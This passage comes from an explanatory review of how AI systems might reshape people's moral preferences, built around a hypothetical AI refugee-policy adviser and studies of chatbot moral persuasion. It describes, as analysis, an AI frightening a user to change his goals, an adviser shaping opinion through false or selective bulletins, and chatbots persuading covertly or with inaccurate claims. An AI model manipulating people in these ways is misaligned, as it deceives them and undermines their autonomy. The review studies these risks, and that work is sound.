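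The rule can also permit frightening people. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI system can worry him about dehydration until he aims for three and drinks two. His original self scores this at 0, compared with −1 if the system leaves him alone. His anxious self scores it at −5, but would score drinking only one unit even lower. ParetoUD therefore selects the policy of worrying him, although he feels worse from day to day. His anxiety doesn't count against the policy because his anxious self is just as anxious when scoring the alternative. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

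### Conditions on how preferences may develop

Kanwal and Tran think ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice, and that systems cannot avoid influencing people anyway. Their framework, Constructive Alignment, lets a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five conditions. Well-being here includes objective flourishing as well as satisfied preferences.

| Condition | What it requires |
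|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values stays below a limit |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end of the period, the person's dissatisfaction with what happened stays below a limit |
| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close to where a baseline policy would have taken them, both at each step and in total |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors in the beliefs behind people's preferences are not expected to grow |
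| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is about what people want, the more it protects their future options |

Epistemic integrity does the most to distinguish the two towns. It rules out false bulletins, as well as accurate stories that leave readers thinking crime is more common than it is. It does not rule out frightening people by letting crime rise, because their fear would then be accurate. To rule that out, the framework depends on its estimate of well-being.

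Inner coherence helps less, because either safety or enough propaganda could end the conflict in someone who wants to be kind to refugees but fears them. Reflective endorsement depends on how the person judges events from their final state of mind, so converted Bob would pass it. Kanwal and Tran mention alternatives, such as requiring endorsement over a longer window, but choose the final state for simplicity.

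Bounded influence treats gains and losses alike. If safety would raise concern for refugees by 40 points and the limit is 5 points a year, the adviser is not allowed to drive out the gang quickly. The limit on the total is even stricter, because it adds up the distance from the baseline at every step. If that limit is 50 points, a lasting rise of 5 points would reach it in ten years.

Kanwal and Tran partly avoid this by allowing different baselines. They suggest comparing an AI teacher's influence with a human tutor's. For the border town, the baseline could be what a competent police force would have achieved, so the rise in concern would not count against the adviser. They admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's preferences already reflect structural harm such as discrimination, addiction or violence. But designers must then decide which circumstances count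 as harmful before they can measure excessive influence.

### Attitudes that deprivation has shaped

Philosophers and economists have long debated how much weight to give preferences that formed under bad conditions. In the philosopher Jon Elster's best-known example, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stopped wanting the grapes because it could not have them, so its indifference is a poor reason for keeping them from it. Yet if only satisfied desires matter, the fox has lost nothing. Elster calls the fox's indifference an adaptive preference. The fox adjusts its desires without knowing it, unlike a Buddhist who deliberately tries to want less.

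The economist Amartya Sen made a similar argument about people who adjust to lasting poverty. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes such adjustment as a common reason for rejecting the view that wellbeing is happiness. Nussbaum (2001) argues in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. Sen and Nussbaum look instead at capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do and be.

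The clearest adaptive preferences in the refugee case may belong to the refugees. After five years in the camp, they may stop asking for flats, and an adviser that relied on their stated wishes would conclude they were content. Residents who have given up on the police may likewise say they only want the government to leave them alone. In both cases, there is good reason to give the stated wish less weight and look at what the people lack.

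This reasoning applies less clearly to residents' low concern for refugees. The fox and the camp's inhabitants undervalue something that would be good for them, so discounting their resignation serves them, whereas discounting residents' wariness mainly serves other people. Doing so may be right, but the government should then justify it by what the town owes refugees rather than claim that it is what residents really want. Pointing out that circumstances produced the wariness doesn't help much, because circumstances would also produce generosity in a secure town.

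Discounting people's stated wishes invites the charge of paternalism. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (Baber, 2017) describes the claim that poor women in the Global South adapt to oppression and may come to prefer conditions that keep them from flourishing. Critics object that such claims treat people who already have little say as unreliable judges of their own lives. Observers may also mistake a sensible choice for an adapted preference. For example, a woman may take a bad job only because every alternative is worse, and she would leave if she had a better offer.

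*Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* explains that a stricter definition of preference can make the problem worse, because if only well-informed or otherwise idealised desires count towards well-being, officials have more excuse to override the desires people actually have. The paper adds that highly idealised preferences cannot guide a social planner in practice. It describes how Sen and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein instead turn to democratic deliberation, in which people examine their wishes together.

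Deliberation would let border-town residents object to the adviser's view of them, and could include the refugees. Frightened people who get their news from the adviser may still deliberate badly. A government can reduce both problems by adding options before it overrides any wishes. It can offer police protection, open some of the flats to refugees who want them, then see what residents and refugees choose. This is still influence, but it is more like the better job offer than like telling the woman what she really wants.

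### What metaethics changes

Whether a town that becomes wary has made a mistake depends partly on what moral truth is. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. They can say that frightened residents have lost sight of what they owe refugees, just as a frightened witness can misjudge how many attackers there were. But realism alone doesn't settle who is mistaken, because a realist can also believe that people owe more to their own group and say that the secure residents have gone wrong.

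Other views hold that moral truth depends on people's attitudes. On a simple version, if everyone came to favor exclusion, exclusion would become right, so the adviser could change what is right by frightening people. Defenders usually appeal to the attitudes people would hold after reflection. They must then say whose attitudes go into that reflection, and whether it starts from the frightened town or the secure one.

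In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) examine a type of argument that might settle this. They begin with someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that the belief came from a pill. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments compare natural selection to the pill. If selection shaped our values to help our ancestors reproduce, without regard to moral truth, those values may be unjustified.

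Buchanan and Powell hypothesize that people develop exclusive concern in response to cues of ancient dangers, which seems to invite such an argument against it. Dale and Saad say that if debunked beliefs about insiders and outsiders thoroughly shaped some people's preferences, designers might exclude those preferences from the target. That would be a reason to ignore the frightened residents' preferences. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI to human aspirations, rejects aggregated human preferences as a target altogether, partly because evolution shaped human values for tribal cohesion and short-term survival. It proposes a floor of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room for different values above it. The floor would forbid false bulletins, but it would not settle the choice between the flats and the camp if both were legal.

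On Buchanan and Powell's account, the same evolved capacity makes people's concern exclusive in danger and allows it to be inclusive in safety. If the capacity's evolutionary origin discredits exclusive concern, it may discredit inclusive concern too. Someone who wants to debunk only exclusive concern therefore needs separate support for inclusive concern. Dale and Saad cite the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that evolution undercuts egoistic values but not impartial benevolence. Dale and Saad don't decide whether such arguments succeed, and they call the standing of debunking arguments in general extremely controversial.

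They mainly argue that designers cannot avoid the issue by choosing a different kind of target. If the target is what people would think when well informed, that information includes evolutionary history. If a procedure combines people's preferences, debunking may affect whose preferences are included. The issue also arises for views that ground morality in attitudes. These views are usually meant to allow for moral error and progress, so their defenders must explain why evolution could not have caused such errors.

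Even a doubtful argument can matter by changing how confident someone should be in a view. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that residents should give refugees a weight of 20% or 60%. Moving refugees from the camp to the flats is worth −20 on the first view and 20 on the second, so the expected value is zero. If a debunking argument lowers the official's confidence in the first view to 30%, the expected value becomes 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20 = 8, in favour of the flats. This calculation assumes that the two views measure value on a common scale, which Dale and Saad list as an unsolved problem for this approach. The result also depends on how far confidence should fall, which they leave open.

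Dale and Saad recommend that AI systems err towards changing their values too little in response to such arguments. They reason that a mistaken change could make a safe system dangerous, while a correct one would not make a dangerous system safe. For example, a system that learned to reject favouring one's own species as tribal might also reject the importance of friends and family. They would also let people correct the system, and they suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only if most or all of its members agreed.

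An adviser built this way would not decide overnight that frightened citizens' views no longer counted. But Dale and Saad's parliament relies on waiting being safer than acting, and they accept that this fails in some settings, such as combat and highway driving. It could also fail in the border town, where the shootings would continue while the parliament debated. They urge caution about changing an AI system's values, which is no reason to delay protecting people, even if protecting them will change what they think.

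## Experiments and surveys on machines as a source of threat

Protecting people from threats changes whom they care about only if feeling threatened affects their concern for others. Researchers can easily test this using machines, because a short article or video can make robots seem more or less dangerous to people's jobs. An AI adviser could also create this threat. If it recommended automating a country's warehouses, some citizens would fear for their jobs, and Buchanan and Powell's hypothesis suggests that they might then care less about refugees.

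### Less help for outsiders

In *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies*, Xu, Zhang and Yu (2025) ran five experiments that used videos, writing tasks or news pages to make robots seem either very threatening or barely threatening. Threat generally made people less willing to help others. In two experiments with 270 people each, collective anxiety (roughly, a shared worry about the group's future) statistically accounted for the drop. In another, 161 people could write letters of encouragement to people in need, and threat reduced this kind of help too.

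The experiment that came closest to measuring moral concern had 400 participants and varied both the threat and whether the person needing help belonged to the participant's own group. Threat significantly lowered willingness to help outsiders but not insiders, as Buchanan and Powell's hypothesis would predict. However, the drops for outsiders and insiders could still be similar in size, even though only one was significant. With four equal groups of 100, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two drops only if it was at least about 0.56 standard deviations, which would be large for the effect of a news page.

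Xu and colleagues also analysed two European surveys. In the 2012 survey of 26,751 people in 27 countries, people who felt more threatened by robots were less supportive of humanitarian aid. The link was weak, with support about 0.07 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation increase in perceived threat. For the 2017 survey of 27,901 people, they compared respondents' fears with a donation index that gives everyone in a country the same score. That analysis can show that fearful people tend to live in countries where people give less, but not that they give less themselves.

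Fear of automation is also associated with hostility to immigrants. *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2020) reports 12 studies with 31,581 participants, including seven that used American and European data from 1986 to 2017. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?*, people who thought automation did workers more harm tended to view immigrants more negatively, even after the analysis adjusted for political ideology and for worries about inflation, unions and offshoring. These adjustments make a general fear of unemployment a less likely explanation, though the association may still arise because some people see threats everywhere.

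The last of the 12 studies was an experiment in which participants decided what percentage of various kinds of workers a cost-cutting company should lay off. Some read that the company was restructuring, and others read that it was adopting technology to do the work. Those who read about the technology chose to lay off a larger percentage of immigrants. Both groups had the same task, so the difference must come from the reason given for the cuts.

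### Robots as the new outsiders

Robots could also make people less prejudiced. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, reasoned that the differences between Christians and Muslims may look small compared with the difference between humans and machines. They call a feeling of closeness to all humans panhumanism, and they expected thinking about robot workers to increase it. They report a total of 3,312 participants across six studies, but the individual samples they report add up to 3,022.

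| Study | People | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | Anxiety about robots against three measures of prejudice | Correlations of −0.16 to −0.25 |
| 2 | 323 | Article saying robots are taking jobs, or article calling them a fad | Prejudice lower by 0.19 to 0.22 standard deviations |
| 3 | 599 | Rating a humanoid robot as well as human groups, or human groups only | Outsiders rated 7.7 points higher on a 100-point scale |
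| 4 | 729 | Sharing out bonuses in an imaginary community with or without robots | Gap between white and Black workers' bonuses down from $4.67 to $1.29 |
| 5 | 583 | Essay about robot workers, or about an anxious moment or breakfast | No overall change in prejudice |
| 6 | 607 | Text and picture about robots in society, or neutral versions | Outsiders rated 5.2 points higher |

Jackson and colleagues pooled the studies and estimate that robots reduce prejudice by 0.26 standard deviations. The average participant who had been thinking about robots would then be more tolerant than about 60% of those who had not. They registered their plans for Studies 3, 4 and 6 in advance, which makes those results more credible.

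Several of the designs allow other explanations. Study 2 had no neutral article, so the article calling robots a fad may have raised prejudice instead. In Study 3, participants rated how they would feel about a robot marrying their child or commanding the army, and almost any human might seem more acceptable by comparison. Participants in Study 6 read about robots without rating one, and the effect was smaller but still clear, which partly addresses this concern.

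Study 5 fits the theory least well. People who wrote about robots placed one more human group, on average, in the same box as themselves, yet they were no less prejudiced than other participants. Jackson and colleagues suspect that dragging groups into boxes was so absorbing that it wiped out the effect on prejudice. In Study 6, which used a simpler measure, both panhumanism and acceptance of outsiders rose. But neither study changed panhumanism separately from thoughts of robots, so robots may affect prejudice in some other way.

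Jackson and colleagues also report the opposite pattern across 37 nations. Those that automated fastest over 42 years also had larger increases in open prejudice, and rising unemployment explained part of the link. Rapid automation causes job losses as well as making people think about robots.

### Naming machines as the cause

If robots can draw hostility away from human outsiders, telling people that machines threaten their jobs might soften their views on immigration. The political scientist Baobao Zhang tested this in three studies. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reported that participants did not change their views on immigration or trade even after seeing evidence that automation was by far the greater risk to jobs. The Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) reported that the information also did not raise support for policies to prepare workers for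 future disruption. The lack of change in views on immigration also counts against the simpler prediction that news of a threat makes people more hostile to immigrants.

Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, notes that Zhang's information corrected people's views of how far automation threatens American jobs. So the participants absorbed the information without changing their politics.

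Ladreit's own experiment used a sample of 2,977 people that matched the US population on age, income, education and other characteristics. Everyone read about a food manufacturer laying off 20% of its workers, but only some learned that machines would replace them. This separated the effect of automation from the effect of bad news about jobs. On average, learning about the machines did not change support for policies such as retraining, taxes on firms, tariffs and limits on immigration. The sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.13 standard deviations, so a big average effect is unlikely.

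One reason may be that the threat felt remote. Readers of the automation story worried more about American jobs in general but did not think their own jobs were at greater risk. They were also more likely to think firms were justified in automating.

People who said that robots or foreign competition had already cost them a job supported nationalist policies more than other people did when the article gave no cause for the layoffs. That difference disappeared when the article named automation. Ladreit concludes that mistaken beliefs about who or what took the jobs have driven part of the backlash against immigrants. This finding comes from a subgroup, so it is less certain than the result for the whole sample.

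Surveys of workers fit the idea of misplaced blame. *Misattributed Blame? Attitudes Toward Globalization in the Age of Automation* (Wu, 2021) found that workers at higher risk of automation in a 2016 national US survey were more likely to favour immigration restrictions and oppose free trade agreements. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Jobs at risk?* describes research by Antti Kaihovaara and Then Im in which the risk of automation affected attitudes to migration far more than the risk of offshoring did. *Automation, Globalization and the (Mis)perception of Risks* (Buzzelli, 2023) found the same misplaced blame in six advanced economies and attributed it to loss of status.

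This means that the cause the refugee adviser gives for a factory closure can matter a great deal. If it published accurate figures on automation, it might reduce hostility to refugees among the workers who had lost most. If it reported only the closures, it would publish nothing false but would leave those workers to decide for themselves who was to blame.

### A preference for hierarchy

Threat can also change what kind of society people want. *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* (Dolan, 2026) describes three experiments in China by Liying Xu, Feng Yu and colleagues. The researchers expected that people who feel they are losing control would prefer a strict hierarchy, because it makes other people's behaviour predictable.

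In the first experiment, 270 people read an article saying either that robots might replace human workers or that robots were a fad. Those who read the threatening version felt less in control of their lives, and people who felt less in control preferred hierarchy more. The second experiment, with 400 people, changed the sense of control directly. After reading one of the articles, half the participants wrote about a time they had been in control, and the rest about an everyday routine. The threat increased the preference for hierarchy only among those who wrote about the routine.

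In a third experiment, 458 people watched videos of robots either succeeding or struggling at tasks such as opening doors. They then read an essay about a society whose laws were either ready for AI or not. Watching capable robots increased the preference for hierarchy only among those who read about the unprepared society.

Reading an essay about good laws was enough to remove the effect, even though such an essay doesn't protect anyone's job. A government might get the same result by regulating AI well and telling people so, or by falsely claiming that its laws were ready.

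Preferring clear ranks is different from caring less about outsiders, though the two may occur together if outsiders occupy the lowest ranks. Yu also cautions that participants may not have distinguished robots from AI, and that people in more egalitarian cultures might react differently.

### How the findings might fit together

Differences in the materials can't fully explain the conflicting results. Xu and colleagues took their news-page method from Jackson and colleagues, but they found less help for outsiders, whereas the earlier study had found less prejudice.

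Jackson and colleagues mostly asked whom people would accept as a neighbour, doctor or son-in-law, while Xu and colleagues asked whom they would help. A threatened person could become more willing to accept a refugee next door but less willing to spend time or money on one. The bonus game is only weak evidence against this. People shared money more equally when robots were present, but they were dividing an imaginary budget among other people, so generosity cost them nothing.

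Whom people see as their rival may also matter. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a humanoid robot looks like a member of another group, which draws humans together, while a self-checkout till looks like an economic change that leaves humans competing for fewer jobs. The layoff experiment by Gamez-Djokic and Waytz creates that competition directly, because keeping one worker means laying off another. Ladreit's participants instead judged national policies, on which many people already side firmly with a party.

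Researchers have tested some of the proposed explanations much better than others.

| Explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Collective anxiety | Xu and colleagues measured it | It accounted statistically for the drop in helping |
| Panhumanism | Jackson and colleagues measured it | It rose in both studies, but prejudice fell overall in only one |
| Competition with immigrants and threats to group values | Gamez-Djokic and Waytz measured both | Both accounted statistically for the link with support for immigration limits |
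| Loss of personal control | The experiments Dolan describes changed it directly | Restoring control removed the effect on hierarchy |
| Robots as a group or as an economic change | No direct test in these studies | Unknown |

Only the test of personal control randomly varied the proposed cause. In the other studies, people who scored high on the measured feeling may also have differed in other ways, such as being more anxious in general. Researchers could settle the question in the last row by describing the same job losses to all participants, but telling half that humanoid robots caused them and the other half that software did. They would then ask everyone to share something of their own with an outsider.

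### Making people feel safe

A jobs programme or better policing would reduce threat, but its effect need not be the opposite of the effect of reading a frightening article. In the best-known experiment on safety, *Superheroes for Change* (2018), Napier, Huang and colleagues asked Americans to imagine having a superpower. Republicans who imagined being invulnerable to physical harm gave more liberal answers on social issues than those who imagined being able to fly. Their economic views did not change. This fits the idea that feeling safe allows people to be more inclusive. However, the experiment did not involve machines, imagining invulnerability for a few minutes is very different from living in a safe neighbourhood, and social liberalism covers much besides concern for outsiders.

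Reassurance about automation has had less consistent effects. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the US and Germany scientific information about automation's likely effects on the labour market. The information reduced their worries, but whether it raised or lowered their demand for government policies depended on their prior beliefs. A reassuring adviser could therefore raise demand in one group of citizens and lower it in another while the national average barely changed.

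Fear can also make people more supportive of sharing. In the experiment that Naked Capitalism's *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023) describes, fear of automation led workers to want higher taxes and more redistribution. They may have wanted this as insurance for themselves, so the result is weak evidence about their concern for others. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, had some of 1,041 British adults use generative AI. This made them more supportive of progressive social policy without making them feel more at risk. Contact with AI can therefore affect political attitudes through something other than fear.

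Evidence on threats in general is just as mixed. In *Fight, Flight, or Vote Right?*, Dong, Lucifora and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 studies of whether conservatives are more sensitive to threat, 11 of which supported the idea. They judge that the association is modest and depends on context. Most of this research examines who reacts strongly to threat, while the feedback loop depends on whether threat changes people. The review also excluded studies only of disgust, which is probably the reaction closest to the disease cues in Buchanan and Powell's account.

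Different threats may shift political views in different directions. Brandt, Turner-Zwinkels and colleagues (2021) compared six kinds of threat in survey answers from 60,378 people in 56 countries and territories. People who felt threatened by violence tended to hold more right-wing cultural views, and those who felt threatened economically tended to hold more left-wing economic views. The pattern had exceptions and varied between countries, and few of the national characteristics the researchers examined explained this variation. If these links are causal, an AI adviser that reduced crime might affect concern for refugees more than one that saved jobs.

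The best support for a lasting effect of security comes from comparisons between generations. Starting in the 1970s, Ronald Inglehart found that Western Europeans who grew up in the prosperity after the Second World War gave more weight to self-expression, and less to economic and physical security, than their elders did. Much of the gap remained as the generations aged, which suggests that upbringing had a lasting effect. But the younger generations also had more schooling and more television, so prosperity may not fully explain the gap.

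### Expected job loss and politics in 2026

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. About 37% of workers thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would replace their job within ten years. The figure was 40% among white-collar workers and 29% among manual and service workers.

Jacobs sorted workers by what they most valued in a job: pay, purpose, community or status. Expecting to lose one's job to AI was not significantly associated with a preference for right-wing or populist parties in any of the four groups. The estimates range from about 9% lower to 11% higher odds of preferring such parties per standard deviation of perceived threat. For status-driven workers, the data are compatible with odds up to about 27% higher, so a modest link is possible.

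Expecting replacement is also a poor measure of feeling threatened. Workers who thought AI more likely to replace them were, on average, less pessimistic about its effect on politics. Among workers who expected replacement, roughly half of those motivated by purpose, community or status thought AI would be good for the availability of work in their industry, compared with 23% of those motivated by pay. But Jacobs found that workers who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry were much more pessimistic about its political effects. Part of that link may arise because both questions ask how good or bad AI will be.

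The survey can't establish causation because it measured respondents only once and didn't experimentally assign the threat. Jacobs points out that politically alienated or pessimistic people may be quicker to think AI will take their jobs, and that people with anti-establishment views may cite AI afterwards to justify them. Controlling for age, income and education doesn't account for an anxious temperament. The Indian sample came from an online panel in which 77% had degrees, so it represents a narrow part of the country's workforce. Voting for a populist party is also only an indirect sign of how much someone cares about outsiders.

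An experiment avoids the problem of telling cause from effect, but the threat it creates may be too weak to matter. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a study by Anil Menon and Zhang in which people read forecasts that placed the arrival of transformative AI anywhere from 2026 to 2060. Shorter timelines made them slightly more anxious about their jobs but did not meaningfully change their support for government responses such as retraining. Because the forecasts raised anxiety so little, the study can't show how serious worry would affect that support.

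### From minutes to years

Laboratory threats last minutes, while Buchanan and Powell's hypothesis concerns how people develop over years. A short experiment can show that concern still shifts in adults, which would support Clarke's suggestion of a switch that works throughout life. A null result would be less informative, because growing up among dangers could greatly affect people's concern even if news stories did not change it in adults.

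Robots are also an odd cue for testing a hypothesis about ancient dangers, since our ancestors never had to compete with machines. If robots didn't change people's concern, that might be because people don't see them as that kind of danger.

How far the refugee adviser could lower concern over time depends largely on how quickly each effect fades, which can't be measured in a single session. Suppose a weekly bulletin lowers concern for refugees by 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the effects in Jackson and colleagues' second study. If half of the accumulated effect fades before the next bulletin, concern never falls by more than 0.4 standard deviations. If only a tenth fades, the drop approaches 2 standard deviations, enough to make an average citizen one of the least concerned in the country. People might also get used to the bulletins, so that each has less effect than the last.

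Researchers could learn more by surveying workers before their factory automates and for several years afterwards, and comparing them with workers at a similar factory that doesn't automate. This would show whether real job loss changes adults' concern and whether the change lasts. Measuring their children's attitudes would take another decade or two. In that time, an adviser that surveyed citizens every year would have updated its target many times.

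## Experiments on moral change after talking with AI

An AI system can also change people's attitudes by talking with them, whether or not it makes them feel threatened. The effects of these conversations are easier to test than those of upbringing or job loss, because experimenters can randomly assign people to chatbots that argue for different positions. But experimenters need to know how much people's moral judgments would have changed without the conversation.

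### How much moral judgments move on their own

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people the same moral questions without trying to persuade them of anything. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as time on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, in shuffled order so that people would not recognise them. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

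On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when nearly every feature favoured the same patient. If someone departs from their usual answer at random 20% of the time, there is a 32% chance that they will answer the same question differently on two occasions. A before-and-after study of hard cases could therefore find that about a third of such a person's answers had changed even though nobody had influenced them.

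Random changes should roughly cancel out in a group's average, but not all of these changes looked random. About half the participants belonged to groups that tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired or working out what mattered to them. A designer would want to ignore the tiredness and follow the change of mind, but Keswani and colleagues could not tell the two apart from the choices alone. If these people had been using an AI adviser, researchers could easily have blamed it for simplifying their moral judgments.

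People with less stable answers were also harder to predict. When Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. For a single language model trained on everyone's choices, the gap was 5 points. Predictions for the least stable people mostly got worse with time after training. An adviser that surveyed citizens only once would therefore become less accurate about some of them over time, even if it influenced no one.

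### Five minutes on someone else's wrongdoing

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate influence on 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). Several acts involved favouritism, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly or a player passing the ball only to close friends.

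Participants rated each act, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the act again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5, and had instructions not to reveal which. In the other four rounds, a chatbot made small talk about subjects such as cats and dogs. Forty-seven people rated the acts again 14 to 16 days later.

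| Rounds | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Small talk (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.74 to 1.58 just after the conversation and more than 1 at follow-up, which make the shifts look larger than they were. Divided by the ordinary spread of the ratings, the immediate changes in the table are about 0.95 standard deviations towards strictness and 0.6 towards leniency. These are still large changes for a five-minute conversation.

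The paper also describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but neither increase was statistically significant. Some of the later change would have happened anyway, because unusually high or low ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again. In the small-talk rounds, for example, acts that people had rated above 5 kept their ratings over the five minutes but were rated somewhat lower two weeks later. The ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same, so the gap between the two sets of ratings narrowed. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence of persistence, but it is also consistent with the effect partly fading.

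A further problem is that the chatbot nearly always pushed towards the middle of the scale. Thinking about an act for five minutes might make anyone's rating more moderate, whichever side the chatbot takes. A neutral conversation about the same act would have tested this, but the control conversations were about something else.

Teng and colleagues conclude that participants did not notice the influence, because participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since people can like a chatbot and still notice that it is influencing them. Participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers moved only slightly at first, and two weeks later there was no overall difference from the small-talk rounds.

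### Chatbots with a moral theory

A chatbot may be able to change people's moral views without steering them toward a particular answer. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o for *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. One reasoned from deontology, which judges acts by moral rules, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges them by their effect on overall well-being.

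In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas about harming someone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone. In half the dilemmas, the harm does more good than bad, so rules and consequences conflict. In the other half, it does too little good, so both count against it. Comparing a person's answers to the two kinds gives separate scores:

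concern for consequences = share of harms rejected when they do too little good − share rejected when they do more good than bad

concern for rules = share rejected when they do more good than bad / (1 − concern for consequences)

For example, if someone rejects nine of the ten harmful acts that do too little good and six of the ten that do more good than bad, they score 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 for consequences and 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86 for rules.

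Each chatbot raised the score that matched its theory and left the other about the same. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in concern for rules and 0.98 in concern for consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues call this decay slight, though the difference in concern for rules had shrunk by about 40%.

This study had no group without a chatbot, but the two chatbots moved people in different directions, which neither noise nor practice with the dilemmas can explain. A more serious worry is that participants answered the same 20 dilemmas at follow-up and may have remembered their conclusions without adopting any principle. Another 34 people dropped out before the end. The main results do not include a check on whether participants noticed that their chatbot always argued from the same theory.

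A second study, with 274 Americans, added a group that had no chatbot. Compared with that group, people who talked with the rule-based chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on rules and 0.75 lower on consequences. People who talked with the other chatbot scored 0.67 higher on consequences.

Participants then rated 11 policies that neither chatbot had been built to discuss, including mandatory vaccination, freedom to have an abortion and torture of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based chatbot, by raising participants' concern for rules, lowered agreement with ten of the policies by 0.22 to 0.52 points on a seven-point scale. They found no such effect for the other chatbot. The estimates cover only one path of influence and rest on more assumptions than a simple comparison of the groups does. The researchers did not measure whether the change in policy views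 lasted.

Participants who talked with the rule-based chatbot became less supportive of both abortion rights and torture, so it did not push them to the left or the right. Lyu and colleagues think this happened because people more worried about breaking moral rules prefer not to act, and every policy was described as new. If so, the wording of a refugee survey could matter a great deal. Citizens influenced in this way might reject whichever option the government called new, whether that was moving refugees into the border town's flats or into a camp.

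### Hidden influence and open argument

The people in both experiments had agreed to discuss moral questions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

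Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument. The open conversation also came at the end of the study, so its effect had less time to fade.

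This is compatible with the result from Hong Kong. Teng and colleagues' chatbot hid its aim but had five minutes to discuss its target subject, while the covert chatbot in the field had to wait for its subject to come up. So the obstacle may be getting people onto the topic, and hiding the purpose may make a chatbot only slightly less persuasive. A refugee adviser that chose the top stories on a national news app could get people onto its topic more easily than a chatbot they use for recipes and emails.

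Small effects might also add up. A shift of one point every eight weeks would total 6.5 points in a year if none of it faded, enough to show up in an annual survey. But an effect this small could just as well level off.

The effect also depends on whether anyone has told the system to persuade. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models changed people's views when researchers told them to argue for a side, but the same models had no measurable effect when they only provided information. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the impressive laboratory results have not shown up in the real world at all. The field experiment gives one plausible reason, though small shifts across a whole country would be hard to detect without a comparison group.

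### How AI compares with expert persuaders

When people hear the whole argument, recent AI models have out-persuaded even human experts, although early systems were no more persuasive than people on average. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK rated a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The experts competed for cash prizes, and the debaters chose the topics and prepared in advance.

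| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how much the conversation changed people's views, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. People who heard more false claims were barely more likely to think that their partner had made things up.

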